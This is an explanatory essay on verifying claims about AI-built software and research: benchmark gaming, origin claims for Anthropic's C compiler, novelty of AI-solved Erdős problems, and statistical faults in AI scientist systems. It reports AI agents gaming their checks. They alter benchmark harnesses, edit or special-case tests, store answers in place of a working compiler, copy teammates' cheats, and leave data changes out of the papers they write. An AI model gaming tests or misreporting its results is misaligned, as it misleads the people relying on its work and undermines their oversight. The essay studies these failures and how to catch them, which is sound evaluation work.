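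Some KernelBench tasks had the same correct answer for every input because an averaging step left only a single number for *softmax*, an operation that turns a set of numbers into shares that add up to 1. A single number's share is always 1, so a program could skip the averaging and everything before it. Sakana's February table includes an 84-fold speed-up on a task with this sequence of steps. If the program took that shortcut, its answers were still right for every input, and the fault lay in the task, which didn't require the calculation it was supposed to test.

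### Luu's regex engine

Dan Luu's *The benchmarkpocalypse* (2026) describes an experiment to see what a current AI agent would do with a hard optimisation task without close supervision. Luu, a programmer who often writes about performance, left an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol to work for a month on a regex engine, a program that searches text for patterns such as "any word ending in -ing". Luu told the agent not to overfit but set up no serious guardrails against it. The target was rebar, a fairly comprehensive set of regex benchmarks, and the baseline was Rust's regex library, which is very fast.

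After about two weeks the new engine roughly matched the Rust library, and after about four weeks it seemed to be 1.4 times as fast. Luu then tested it on a holdout, the benchmarks of the search tool ripgrep, and it was 10 times slower than the Rust library on the cases that finished. Other cases took so long that Luu stopped waiting for them, so the tenfold figure understates how slow the engine was.

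Luu then told the agent that its work would be judged on a holdout. After the agent did more work, the engine was 2.4 times slower on the holdout, or 4 times slower on the cases Luu thought mattered. This is a large improvement for one sentence of instruction, but Luu tried it only once here and didn't compare it with an agent that did the same extra work without the warning.

The lead on rebar turned out to be false as well. The agent had changed how the benchmarks called its engine, which allowed optimisations that the normal setup doesn't permit. When Luu restored the normal setup, the engine was 1.5 times slower than the Rust library. The holdout exposed the overfitting in the original claim, but Luu found the altered setup only by inspecting it.

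After a few more hours, the agent reported that its engine was 1.28 times as fast, but Luu found more shortcuts within a minute. With those removed, the engine was 1.4 times slower. After another night, the agent claimed the engine was 1.5 times as fast, and Luu stopped checking.

The 1.4-fold lead was a geometric mean over all the benchmarks, which gives each one equal weight. A few extreme results can dominate such an average. If a new engine is as fast as the old one on nine benchmarks and 29 times as fast on the tenth, the geometric mean is 29^(1/10), or 1.40. Anyone who sees a claim like this should ask for the individual results and look at the largest first.

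Luu warns that these numbers are more likely than usual to be wrong. The first draft took about half an hour, and a minute or two with each of two benchmarks was enough to find a fault in both. Luu also claims to know almost nothing about regex performance or how people use regexes, knowledge needed to weight the benchmarks properly. The new engine is faster for some uses, but the comparison may favour it because it has special code for the test machine's processor. The exact ratios are therefore uncertain, but the claimed lead reversed each time Luu corrected the setup, and that finding doesn't depend on the exact ratios.

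### How common gaming is

Published rates of reward hacking range from almost zero to over 90%, largely because researchers count different things.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* by having a language model change the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradict the task descriptions. For instance, a description might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. They instructed the AI being tested to follow the description and to stop and report any conflict. A program can therefore pass only if the AI disobeyed its instructions, so the pass rate serves as a cheating rate.

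On 349 tasks adapted from SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% when one test expected a wrong result and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of 103 shorter contest problems when one test expected a wrong result. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a particular test or counted how often it had run. GPT-5 once created an object that counts as equal to any piece of text, which made two contradictory tests both pass.

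A few of these passes may have resulted from misunderstandings. Claude Opus 4.1 satisfied one altered test by giving an outdated setting priority over its replacement, and described this as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had invented the excuse or misread the task. The rates also apply only to tasks that could not be passed honestly, so GPT-5's 76% does not estimate how often it cheated in ordinary work.

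*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, tested agents based on three leading models on tasks they could solve. The agents repeatedly revised a program while seeing its score on public tests, and the researchers kept other tests hidden. An optimisation counted as reward hacking if it raised the public score without a gain on the hidden tests. By this standard, 73.8% of the optimisations on KernelBench were reward hacking, as were 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems. The rate rose from 26.4% after 10 optimisation steps to 57.8% after 100.

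That count includes ordinary overfitting, so it does not show that three quarters of the agents' optimisations were cheats. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured a similar gap on 30 larger tasks and read some of the programs. They found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent had built parts that worked alone but not together. One database passed every visible test of single features but only 35% of the hidden tests, which combined those features. Combining features is also harder, so part of such a gap may come from ordinary bugs.

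Zhao and colleagues found one extreme exploit. An agent asked to write a C compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a table. Its 2,900-line "compiler" looked up each test program and printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the system kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

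Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more on impossible tasks, while Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps for stronger models on solvable ones. These results are compatible, because greater ability can only help a model get around the tests when a task is impossible, but it also makes the honest solution easier to reach when the task is solvable. *Kevin* offers a similar explanation for the copying by smaller models, which earned a reward for a copied program when they couldn't write a correct one.

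More optimisation does not always lead to more gaming. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports that reward hacking declined over successive generations of agents that rewrote their own supporting software. The researchers measured this on 38 combinations of GPU task and setting that were not used to select the agents, but they could not tell which rewrites caused the decline.

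In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether agents learn reward hacking from each other. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents and six commercial models, but about 80% of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received an ImpossibleBench problem with one wrong expected answer. The rules forbade writing code for particular tests and allowed the agent to abort and explain why.

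Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too. Part of this difference came from telling teams, in their instructions, that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents were told this and had nothing in the record, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not told this. In another experiment, seeing one accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96%.

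Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. A visible cheat gives other agents a working method, even if it is marked as not to be used. Vaid also placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

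The effect had limits. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. None of 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem, although in a separate experiment, agents cheated more on the next problem in the same conversation if they had seen an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and no honest program could pass, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary projects. Errors in a large program written by many agents may not be independent, so a tester who finds one gamed check should look for the same trick in everything built from the same shared record.

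### What the remedies catch

A holdout is the best general defence against overfitting and stored answers, as the table-based compiler shows. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests completely, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks, because visible tests also help programmers who don't cheat. A holdout becomes less effective with reuse. Each time the developers report the holdout score and let the AI continue, they reveal a little about the hidden cases, so the holdout eventually becomes an ordinary benchmark.

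Showing the AI more of the tests is less reliable. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

Hidden tests don't help if the grader itself is faulty, because the fault affects them too. Isolated grading fixes this by keeping the AI's program from reaching the tests, the clock or the reference answer. Making the tests read-only stops an AI from editing them, but the AI can still write code that recognises them. For GPU programs, the grader can run the new program in a separate process before the reference and fill the program's output memory with junk, so that a program that writes nothing returns junk.

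Catching stored answers with fresh inputs may require many inputs. Li and colleagues found the usual five insufficient, so they tested each GPU program on 1,000 random inputs. But fresh inputs alone would not have exposed Sakana's program, because if the grader runs PyTorch on the new inputs first, it leaves the correct answers for those inputs in memory.

Impossible tasks are a good way to test a model and its instructions, because a pass is hard to explain except by cheating. They don't show whether a particular program is sound. The result also depends heavily on how the prompt is worded. On one set of problems, GPT-5's cheating rate was 92% with a loose prompt and 1% with a strict one. Giving the model a way to stop and ask for human help lowered GPT-5's rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, though the same option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. People who commission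 AI-written software could adopt this remedy, which takes little effort.

Reviewers can also look for cheating by reading the programs. *ImpossibleBench* tested AI models as reviewers. The models caught 86–89% of the cheats on short problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks, where the code is longer and the justifications for cheating are more convincing. In the ICLR workshop study, asking an agent to criticise its own work reduced reward hacking on KernelBench by 17 to 19 points in some cases, but had no consistent effect on ALE-Bench and sometimes made matters worse.

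Later users of a published result may have to do this screening themselves. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares new GPU programs with those in Sakana's public archive. For each of 59 problems, the researchers took the fastest archived program marked as correct. If a review classified that program as gaming or as mere PyTorch code, they moved to the next fastest.

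### Legitimate optimisations that look like cheats

Strict screening leads to the opposite error of rejecting legitimate programs, because a good optimisation, like a cheat, often avoids work. Li and colleagues report a 64-fold speed-up on a task that multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one. A diagonal matrix contains only zeros outside its diagonal, but the PyTorch reference carried out the full multiplication. The AI's program instead multiplied each row of the ordinary matrix by the matching diagonal entry, which gives the same result.

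For matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, this reduces 137 billion operations to about 17 million. On the chip in the earlier example, the arithmetic would take less than a microsecond. A tester who applied the 6.9-millisecond limit would wrongly call this program a fraud, so the limit must come from the task, not from the reference's method. Sakana's claimed 57-fold speed-up for diagonal matrices may have been genuine for the same reason. But the baseline was poor in both cases, and a programmer who had written the operation sensibly in PyTorch would gain far less.

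One way to judge a suspicious shortcut is to change everything that isn't part of the task and see if the program still works. The diagonal shortcut gives the right answer for any numbers, order of runs or machine, but Sakana's program failed when main_horse changed the order of runs.

Luu's engine is a harder case. In one benchmark, it had to count the matches of a pattern that matches any ordinary text exactly once, from beginning to end. The engine returned the count without reading the text. Luu calls this cheating, which is fair if the benchmark is meant to measure how fast an engine reads. But the answer is right for practically any text, and a careful human programmer might add the same shortcut. The shortcut is a legitimate optimisation for that pattern, but the result is not evidence of how fast the engine searches.

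The purpose of the claim also matters. When a stronger model in *Kevin* rewrote only the simple steps of a task and left the one most worth optimising in PyTorch, the researchers stopped rewarding any program that used PyTorch's own operations. That makes sense for training a model to write GPU programs, but a company that only wants faster software should not object to a program that leaves one step to a well-tuned library.

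Automatic detectors also make mistakes of this kind. Aaron Johnson's *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish* describes an attempt at a public METR challenge in GPU programming that screens entries for reward hacking. Johnson added a standard setting that can reduce waiting for memory. The program passed the correctness tests, and the AI reviewer judged it legitimate, but the system flagged it with "REWARD HACKING DETECTED" and barred it from the leaderboard. The entry was slightly slower than Johnson's earlier version, at about 423,000 elements a second compared with about 430,000. This is one participant's account, and it doesn't establish what triggered the flag.

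When gaming is rare, even a fairly good detector will wrongly flag many legitimate programs. Suppose that 50 programs in a hypothetical set of 1,000 game their checks, and that a detector catches 60% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 30 programs that game their checks and about 48 that don't, so most of its flags are wrong. A flag is a good reason to examine a program, but a public accusation of cheating needs evidence that others can reproduce, such as an input on which the program fails or a change in the run order that makes its answer wrong.

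## Who or what produced the result

An input that breaks a program shows that the program is wrong, but not who wrote it or where its parts came from. People who announce AI-built work often also describe its origin, usually with one of four terms.

| Term | Strict meaning | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | The maker wrote every important part and borrowed none | A list of permitted libraries and tools, and a check of what actually runs |
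| Clean-room | The maker worked from a description and had never seen the original's code | A record of what the maker had access to, before and during the work |
| Autonomous | No person did any of the work in question | The prompts, a list of human interventions, and the *trace log*, a step-by-step record of what the AI did |
| New | Nobody had made or found the same thing before | A search of earlier work by people who know the subject |

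A result can meet one of these standards and fail another. A student who writes a compiler alone and without libraries has made it from scratch, but the compiler is hardly new.

### Anthropic's C compiler

Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published on 5 February 2026, made the first three claims about one program. Carlini, an Anthropic researcher who also worked on *ImpossibleBench*, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler in Rust. A short script started a new session for each agent whenever it finished a task. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working copy of Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors.

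GCC, the established compiler, did part of this work. An x86 computer starts in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows only 32 kilobytes for the code that runs in that mode. Claude's compiler produced over 60 kilobytes, so it called GCC for this step, and Carlini wrote that Claude "simply cheats here". In the demonstration video, GCC also supplied the assembler, which turns a compiler's output into machine code, and the linker, which joins the pieces into one program. Carlini disclosed all of this in a list of limitations. The agents later wrote their own assembler and linker, which are now the default, according to Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, the introductory file published with the code.

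Within hours of the release, somebody reported that the compiler could not compile the "hello world" example in the project's own instructions, a program that only prints a greeting. *CCC vs GCC* (2026), an outsider's test of the compiler, traces the failure to two small files, stddef.h and stdarg.h, which the compiler looked for in the wrong folders. The complaint drew 288 thumbs-up, but looking in the wrong folders is no evidence that the compiler can't translate C. A C compiler normally comes with its own copies of those files, so the failure suggests instead that Claude's compiler was relying on another compiler's copies.

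The same tester then ran the compiler on all 2,844 C files in a standard x86 version of Linux 6.9, and every file compiled without an error. But the linker reported 40,784 errors and produced no kernel (the core of the operating system). The tester blamed faulty tables in the compiler's output. This counts against Carlini's claim for x86, but it doesn't show that Carlini's own build failed. The agents were still changing the code, so Carlini and the tester may have used different revisions.

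### What the human supplied

Carlini wrote none of the compiler. The one human-written paragraph in Anthropic's introductory file credits Claude with all the code and documentation, and describes the human role as writing test cases for Claude to pass. Carlini's longer account describes a broader role, with most of the effort going into the tests, the agents' working environment and the automatic feedback they received. When new features kept breaking old ones, Carlini added a check to stop this. Carlini also assigned some agents jobs such as merging duplicate code or criticising the design.

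Carlini's most important contribution may have been a way to divide the work of debugging the Linux kernel among the agents. Agents can each take a different failure in a test suite, but the kernel is a single huge program, and all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini wrote a script that let them work on different files by compiling most of the kernel with GCC and a random remainder with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in that remainder. If it broke, the script could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again. With one bad file among 2,844, halving the number of possible files each time would find it in about 12 builds.

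One reader, quoted in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost*, said this kind of help limits the claim of autonomy. The objection is fair, but Carlini's earlier attempts at the same task with previous Claude 4 models suggest that the choice of model mattered a great deal too. Opus 4.5 wrote a compiler that passed large test suites but could not build any large project. Opus 4.6 got much further with the same person in charge, although Carlini may also have improved the tests and scripts between attempts.

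Describing autonomy task by task is more informative than calling the whole project autonomous or not. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building an AI model for mathematics and search, rates AI's autonomy in the developers' work on a five-level scale. Running experiments and deploying the model were rated level 4, while designing its architecture was rated level 2. On that approach, Carlini's agents were highly autonomous at writing and debugging code, but a person chose the project and decided what would count as progress. An agent that works alone for a week may still produce a useless program, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which has its own scale from 0 to 5, recommends reporting autonomy separately from capability and reliability.

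The tests also shaped the code. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system and its C compiler Clang, examined the project's code and history. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) called the compiler "a competent textbook implementation" such as a strong undergraduate team might build. He considered this a milestone but saw nothing novel in the compiler. Some design choices seemed to him aimed at passing the tests, and he expected the compiler to do poorly on other programs.

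Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) describes a weakness of this kind. The blog's author, who has written industrial compilers, found that Claude's compiler handled many obscure features of C but failed to reject many invalid programs, such as ones that do arithmetic on a whole record of data. The author attributed this failure to the training data, which consists of code that compiles. Carlini's choice of targets may have contributed as much, because projects like Linux and SQLite also contain only valid code.

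### The dispute over "clean-room"

In a traditional clean-room project, one team studies a product and writes a description of what it does. A second team, whose members have never seen the product's code, writes a new program from that description. If the owner later alleges copying, the second team can defend itself by showing that it never had access to the code. This defence works even if the two programs are similar.

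Carlini called the compiler a clean-room implementation because Claude had no internet access during the work and the program depends only on Rust's standard library. These facts mean that the agents could not download GCC's source code and did not wrap somebody else's compiler in a new interface. Neither fact concerns what the model had learned before the project began. One critic quoted by InfoQ objected that Anthropic had trained the agents "on the same code they were asked to reproduce".

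Lattner thinks the training data clearly included the code of both LLVM and GCC, and writes that Claude "effectively translated large swaths" of them into Rust. He points out that the compiler uses terms such as GetElementPtr and Mem2Reg, which LLVM developers would recognise. These names are good evidence that the model knew LLVM, but weaker evidence that it translated its code, since a programmer who had only read LLVM's documentation might use them too.

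Lattner finds it ridiculous to criticise the project for learning from existing compilers, because he learned from GCC himself when he built Clang. That is a reasonable defence of the practice, but it doesn't justify the term "clean-room". A programmer who had studied GCC's source would not qualify for the second team either. If Lattner is right about the training data, the project can accurately be called "written offline, without outside libraries" but not "clean-room", however original its code may be.

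Whether the agents copied code is a separate question, and several tests could help answer it:

- **Searching for the same text.** The author of Shape of Code suspected that the compiler consisted of pieces of existing ones, searched for a selection of its comments and found no matches. This is evidence against word-for-word copying. It is weak evidence against translation, because a model that rewrote a compiler in Rust would probably reword the comments too.
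- **Looking for shared accidents.** Two programmers who follow the same textbook will write similar code, but they are unlikely to choose the same misspelt name or the same pointless order of steps. A shared bug would be less telling here than usual, because the agents compared their compiler with GCC and could have picked up the bug from its behaviour.
- **Testing the model's memory.** A tester can give the model the first lines of a GCC file and ask it to continue. A long exact continuation would show that the model can reproduce the file, but not that it did so in this project.
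- **Changing the task.** A tester can describe a programming language invented after the model's training and ask for a compiler. Success would show that the agents can do more than reproduce C compilers, although they could still use general methods learned from them.

Lattner also mentions observers who found standard header files and utility code that closely resembled existing versions. The C standard specifies much of what a header contains, so a useful comparison has to examine the parts it doesn't specify. An ordinary installation of GCC includes such headers, so if the agents' machines had GCC, the agents could have copied the files without internet access. Carlini's script saved a log of each session, and anyone with those logs should be able to check whether an agent opened the installed headers.

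None of these tests can establish that exposure to GCC made no difference. For that, somebody would have to train the model again without any compilers in its data and repeat the project.

### The Erdős problems that were already solved

In mathematics, the corresponding question is whether somebody else had already solved the problem. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left behind more than a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Manchester, collects them on a website that marks each one as open or solved.

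In October 2025, the mathematician Mark Sellke of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had identified solutions to ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", which had all "been open for decades". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes both posts, along with a reply from Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems, that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems. "Open" on the site meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. The Decoder reports that Weil deleted the post and the researchers admitted the mistake.

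Sellke's wording was accurate, and the error came when "listed as open" became "previously unsolved". Finding the existing solutions was still useful. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) reports that one solution was in a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. Another was in a paper that mentioned neither Erdős nor the problem and used different vocabulary, so an ordinary web search would have been unlikely to find it.

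Bubeck and colleagues also describe a case in which GPT-5 did not name the source of a proof. Two researchers asked it about an unpublished question on error-correcting codes, and after several wrong arguments it gave an elegant proof of one half of the answer. They were delighted until they learned that Noga Alon had published the full answer nearly three years earlier. GPT-5's proof was identical to Alon's. When someone later asked a fresh copy of GPT-5 Pro what it knew about the question, it named Alon's paper.

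### How people check novelty

Other researchers can easily use that second query as a check. After an AI produces a result, they can describe it to a fresh copy of the model, ask who has already published it, and look up whatever it cites. If several searches find nothing, the result is more likely to be new. Bubeck and colleagues call failed searches a "soft certificate" because they can never rule out an overlooked paper.

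Researchers at Google DeepMind found that this checking took longer than checking the mathematics. In December 2025 they ran an agent on the 700 problems then marked open on Bloom's site. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what happened to the 200 answers that people could definitely mark right or wrong:

| Outcome | Answers |
|---|---|
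| Wrong | 137 |
| Technically correct, but for a question Erdős did not mean to ask | 50 |
| Correct, but the solution was already published | 9 |
| Correct and apparently new | 4 |

At one point the team counted nine apparently new answers. The number fell as they searched further, consulted outside experts and published their findings, always because an answer was found in the existing literature rather than because of a mathematical error. A proof checker such as Lean would not have helped, because it accepts any correct proof, whether or not the theorem is new.

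For five of the nine published solutions, the agent itself found the earlier work. For the other four, it produced solutions that people later found in print. The team searched the agent's reasoning logs to make sure it had not taken these four directly from the papers. But the team can't tell from the logs what the model absorbed in training, and it warns of "subconscious plagiarism", in which an AI repeats something it has learned without naming the source.

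Two later cases from Bloom's site had different outcomes. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a solution to problem 333, which he and Liam Price believed was the first Erdős problem solved entirely by a language model. A few hours later another user found the answer in a 1977 paper by Erdős, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). By 4 January the pair had a solution to problem 728. A forum member who had often found earlier versions of supposedly new results looked for an earlier solution to this problem and found none.

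Some participants in the forum thought the AI had relied on a person's mathematical observation to solve problem 728, and so had not solved it autonomously. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls this a misunderstanding and notes that the mathematician Terence Tao vouched for the result's autonomy. The theorem was apparently new, but Barreto has stressed that the argument closely follows earlier human work.

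AI systems have since solved famous open problems outright. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. Mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture, so the literature was unlikely to contain an overlooked refutation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), a post quoted by thezvi in *New Math from OpenAI*. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, no fast method can beat the known approximations unless P equals NP. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward a proof for as long as he had known her.

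A failed search for an earlier solution is much better evidence that none exists for a problem like the Unique Games Conjecture than for problem 333. Specialists had followed the conjecture closely for years and would almost certainly have heard of a proof. Hardly anybody was watching problem 333, so its answer could stay unnoticed in print for 48 years.

### One success out of how many attempts

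Even a new and autonomous result may have been lucky. Suppose an AI system succeeds at a task in one run out of 20. If its makers run it 50 times, they have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of getting at least one success to show. A system that succeeds nine times out of ten could produce the same demonstration, so a single success shows that the system can do the task, but not how reliably.

Knowing the number of attempts would help a lot in estimating how often the system succeeds. If one of 50 runs worked, the true success rate is probably between 0.05% and 11% (the 95% confidence interval). That range is wide, but it rules out a system that works most of the time.

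Shape of Code uses simple probabilities to explain why a large program needs repeated attempts. If an AI has a 90% chance of getting each file right, it has only a 31% chance of getting 11 files right in one attempt. With 13 attempts, the chance that at least one gets all 11 right is about 99%. Repeated attempts do not count against the finished program, provided the tests can identify the right attempt and the reported cost includes the failures. Carlini's $20,000, for example, covered all of the nearly 2,000 sessions.

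Selection among problems is easier to overlook. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten mathematical results and said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noticed that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI confirmed there had been failures. If there were 90 failures (an invented number) and every attempt cost $2,000, each solution would have cost $20,000 with the failures included.

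Other announcements have included the number of problems tried. In May a DeepMind team reported solving 9 of 353 Erdős problems at a few hundred dollars per problem. At $300 for each problem tried, each solution cost nearly $12,000. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, after trying about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It later withdrew three. The success rate was roughly 18% if each manuscript counts as one problem, or 9% if each group does. Either figure is a much better measure of reliability than a list of the best theorems.

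People can also get the denominator wrong. Feng and colleagues' 13 correct answers came from 700 problems, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that 13/700 is not a success rate for proofs. Most of the 13 were old solutions, and an unknown number of the 700 problems had been solved before the agent started.

Failed attempts don't make a correct proof wrong, but they matter if someone uses the proof as evidence that a new model is better than the old ones. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* objects that OpenAI might have reached the unit distance result by trying many Erdős problems until it solved one, and that an older model might have done as well. The essay reports that a mathematician got the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the result. By then the answer was public, so hints in the prompt may have helped. A fair comparison would give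 both models the same problems, prompts and budget before anyone knew the answers.

Selecting which results to publish is most dangerous when the check on them is weak. DeepMind's agent produced 700 answers. Its AI checker kept 212 as possibly correct, but at least 137 of those were wrong. If the researchers had published the most convincing few without expert review, they could easily have announced false proofs.

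### What a record of human intervention should contain

Most of these disputes would be shorter if claimants kept a record as the work went on. It should contain:

- every prompt, and every file that people supplied, including tests, specifications and hints
- the model version, and the tools, outside programs and internet access it had
- each later intervention, with the time, what the person had seen and what they changed, including changes to the tests
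- all code or text that people wrote, edited or removed, both during the run and afterwards
- the number of runs and problems tried, the total cost, and how somebody chose the result on display
- the unedited trace logs
- for a claim of novelty, who searched for earlier work, where and when.

Much of this information is available for Anthropic's compiler. Carlini published the script that ran the agents, the total cost and an account of the main interventions, and Anthropic released the full history of the code. But the prompts were still missing when Shape of Code examined the project later that month. Shape of Code guessed that people had given Claude a detailed specification of how the compiler's stages should connect. Carlini says he asked for certain features, such as an internal format that makes optimisation easier, but gave no detail on how to build them. The prompts would show which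 description is closer.

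## When the AI's output is a research finding

Complete trace logs can show who did a piece of research, but its conclusion may still be false. When an AI system builds a browser, people want the browser itself. In research, the code is only a tool for investigating something else, such as how galaxies cluster or which of two methods works better. The code can run without errors and calculate everything correctly even though the data, comparison or statistics don't support the claim.

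*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) mentions models that got top scores on questions about chest X-rays without receiving the X-rays. The models probably inferred the answers from patterns in the wording of the questions. Even if the scores were calculated correctly, they were no evidence that the models could read an X-ray.

### Four faults that make a method look better

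Suppose an AI system develops a spam filter and reports that the filter beats existing ones. The system would normally divide its emails into three parts. The filter learns from the *training set*, the system uses the *validation set* to choose among versions, and it holds out the *test set* to measure the final version once. The comparison can still go wrong in four ways.

The first is an *easy benchmark*. If the test emails are all crude, old-fashioned spam, the filter may catch 99% of them and still miss most of what spammers send today. The figure is accurate for the test emails, but it doesn't support the claim, which was about email in general.

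*Leakage* means that information from the test set reaches the filter before the test. Spammers send the same message to thousands of people, so copies may be in both the training set and the test set. The filter can then recognise a test message from its training data, which it couldn't do with new spam.

*Misuse of metrics* means reporting a measure that makes the method look good but doesn't fit the purpose. If 95 of every 100 emails are genuine, a filter that lets everything through is right 95% of the time but catches no spam.

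The fourth fault is *selecting results after seeing them*. Suppose the system makes 20 versions of the filter, each right 80% of the time, and tests them all on the same 100 emails. Luck moves each score by about four percentage points, so the best of the 20 will score about 87% on average if their errors are independent. With 10,000 test emails, the best would score less than 81% on average. Selecting among versions is most misleading when the test set is small.

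Human researchers make these mistakes too. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) cites a survey that had catalogued 648 papers with leakage across 30 fields by mid-2024. It also measures the effect of several kinds of leakage across 2,047 datasets. Using holdout scores to choose a model or its settings raised AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, by 0.013 to 0.045. That is a small error for a method far ahead of its rivals, but many published improvements are no larger.

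An AI system can make such mistakes much faster than a person. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues that AI systems could test hundreds or thousands of hypotheses before anyone corrects the errors. If 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, and experiments confirm 80% of the true ones and, by chance, 5% of the false ones, the system will confirm 80 true hypotheses and 45 false ones. If it publishes only these positive results, 36% of them will be wrong. The paper presents its argument as a warning and doesn't claim that current systems have already caused all the failures it describes.

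### Sakana's AI Scientist

In 2024 Sakana AI, the company behind the AI CUDA Engineer, released the AI Scientist, which proposes ideas in machine learning, runs experiments and writes papers about them. Joeran Beel, Min-Yen Kan and Moritz Baumgart evaluated it independently in early 2025. Nearly half of its experiments failed because of coding errors, it labeled known ideas as new, and some of its papers contained invented results. One experiment was supposed to save energy. Its code ran and the AI Scientist reported better accuracy, but that did not show whether the new method saved energy, and the method used more computing power.

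That evaluation is now mostly of historical interest. The second version of the AI Scientist no longer needs a human-written code template for each topic, and in 2025 one of its papers passed peer review for a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. *Nature* published a paper on the system in 2026. But workshop reviewers mainly judge the paper itself, and most of the four faults occur before anyone writes it.

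### A puzzle with a hidden rule

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for all four faults in the second version of the AI Scientist and in another open-source system, Agent Laboratory. They invented a new task for the systems because the underlying models might have memorized the answers to a well-known one during training.

Each item in the task is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule accepts or rejects it. A rule might accept only rows with exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. The systems had to develop a program that learned the rule from labelled examples. Because Luo and colleagues made the data, they could control its difficulty and calculate the best score an honest program could be expected to get.

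To test whether the systems favored easy benchmarks, the researchers prepared 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them meaningless names and shuffled their order. Each system had to choose four. When the AI Scientist also saw the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of its selections came from the easiest of five groups, compared with 18% when it didn't see the scores. Easy datasets had higher previous scores, so the bias is real, but the system may have been selecting for strong results rather than easy work. Agent Laboratory mostly ignored difficulty, taking the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice.

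The leakage test used deliberately wrong labels. If 20% of the test labels are wrong, a program that has learned the rule perfectly will agree with only 80% of them. A score well above 80% suggests that the program has seen the wrong labels in advance. Luo and colleagues ran each system 20 times, with 20% or 30% of the labels wrong, and found no case in which either system peeked at the test data.

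Five of the AI Scientist's runs beat the limit, three of them with a score of 100%, because the system had used only part of the data or generated its own, which would not have contained the wrong labels. Agent Laboratory also replaced the data in one run and used a subset in another, where it scored 71% against a limit of 70%, a difference that could easily be luck in a small subset. The more serious problem is that neither of Agent Laboratory's two papers mentioned the change, and some of the AI Scientist's papers didn't either. A reader would have taken 100% as the score on the original task.

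Comparing scores with the limit would reveal leakage only if the leakage raised a program's score above it. A program can have access to some test answers and still score below the limit. Several of Agent Laboratory's programs scored around 50%, no better than guessing.

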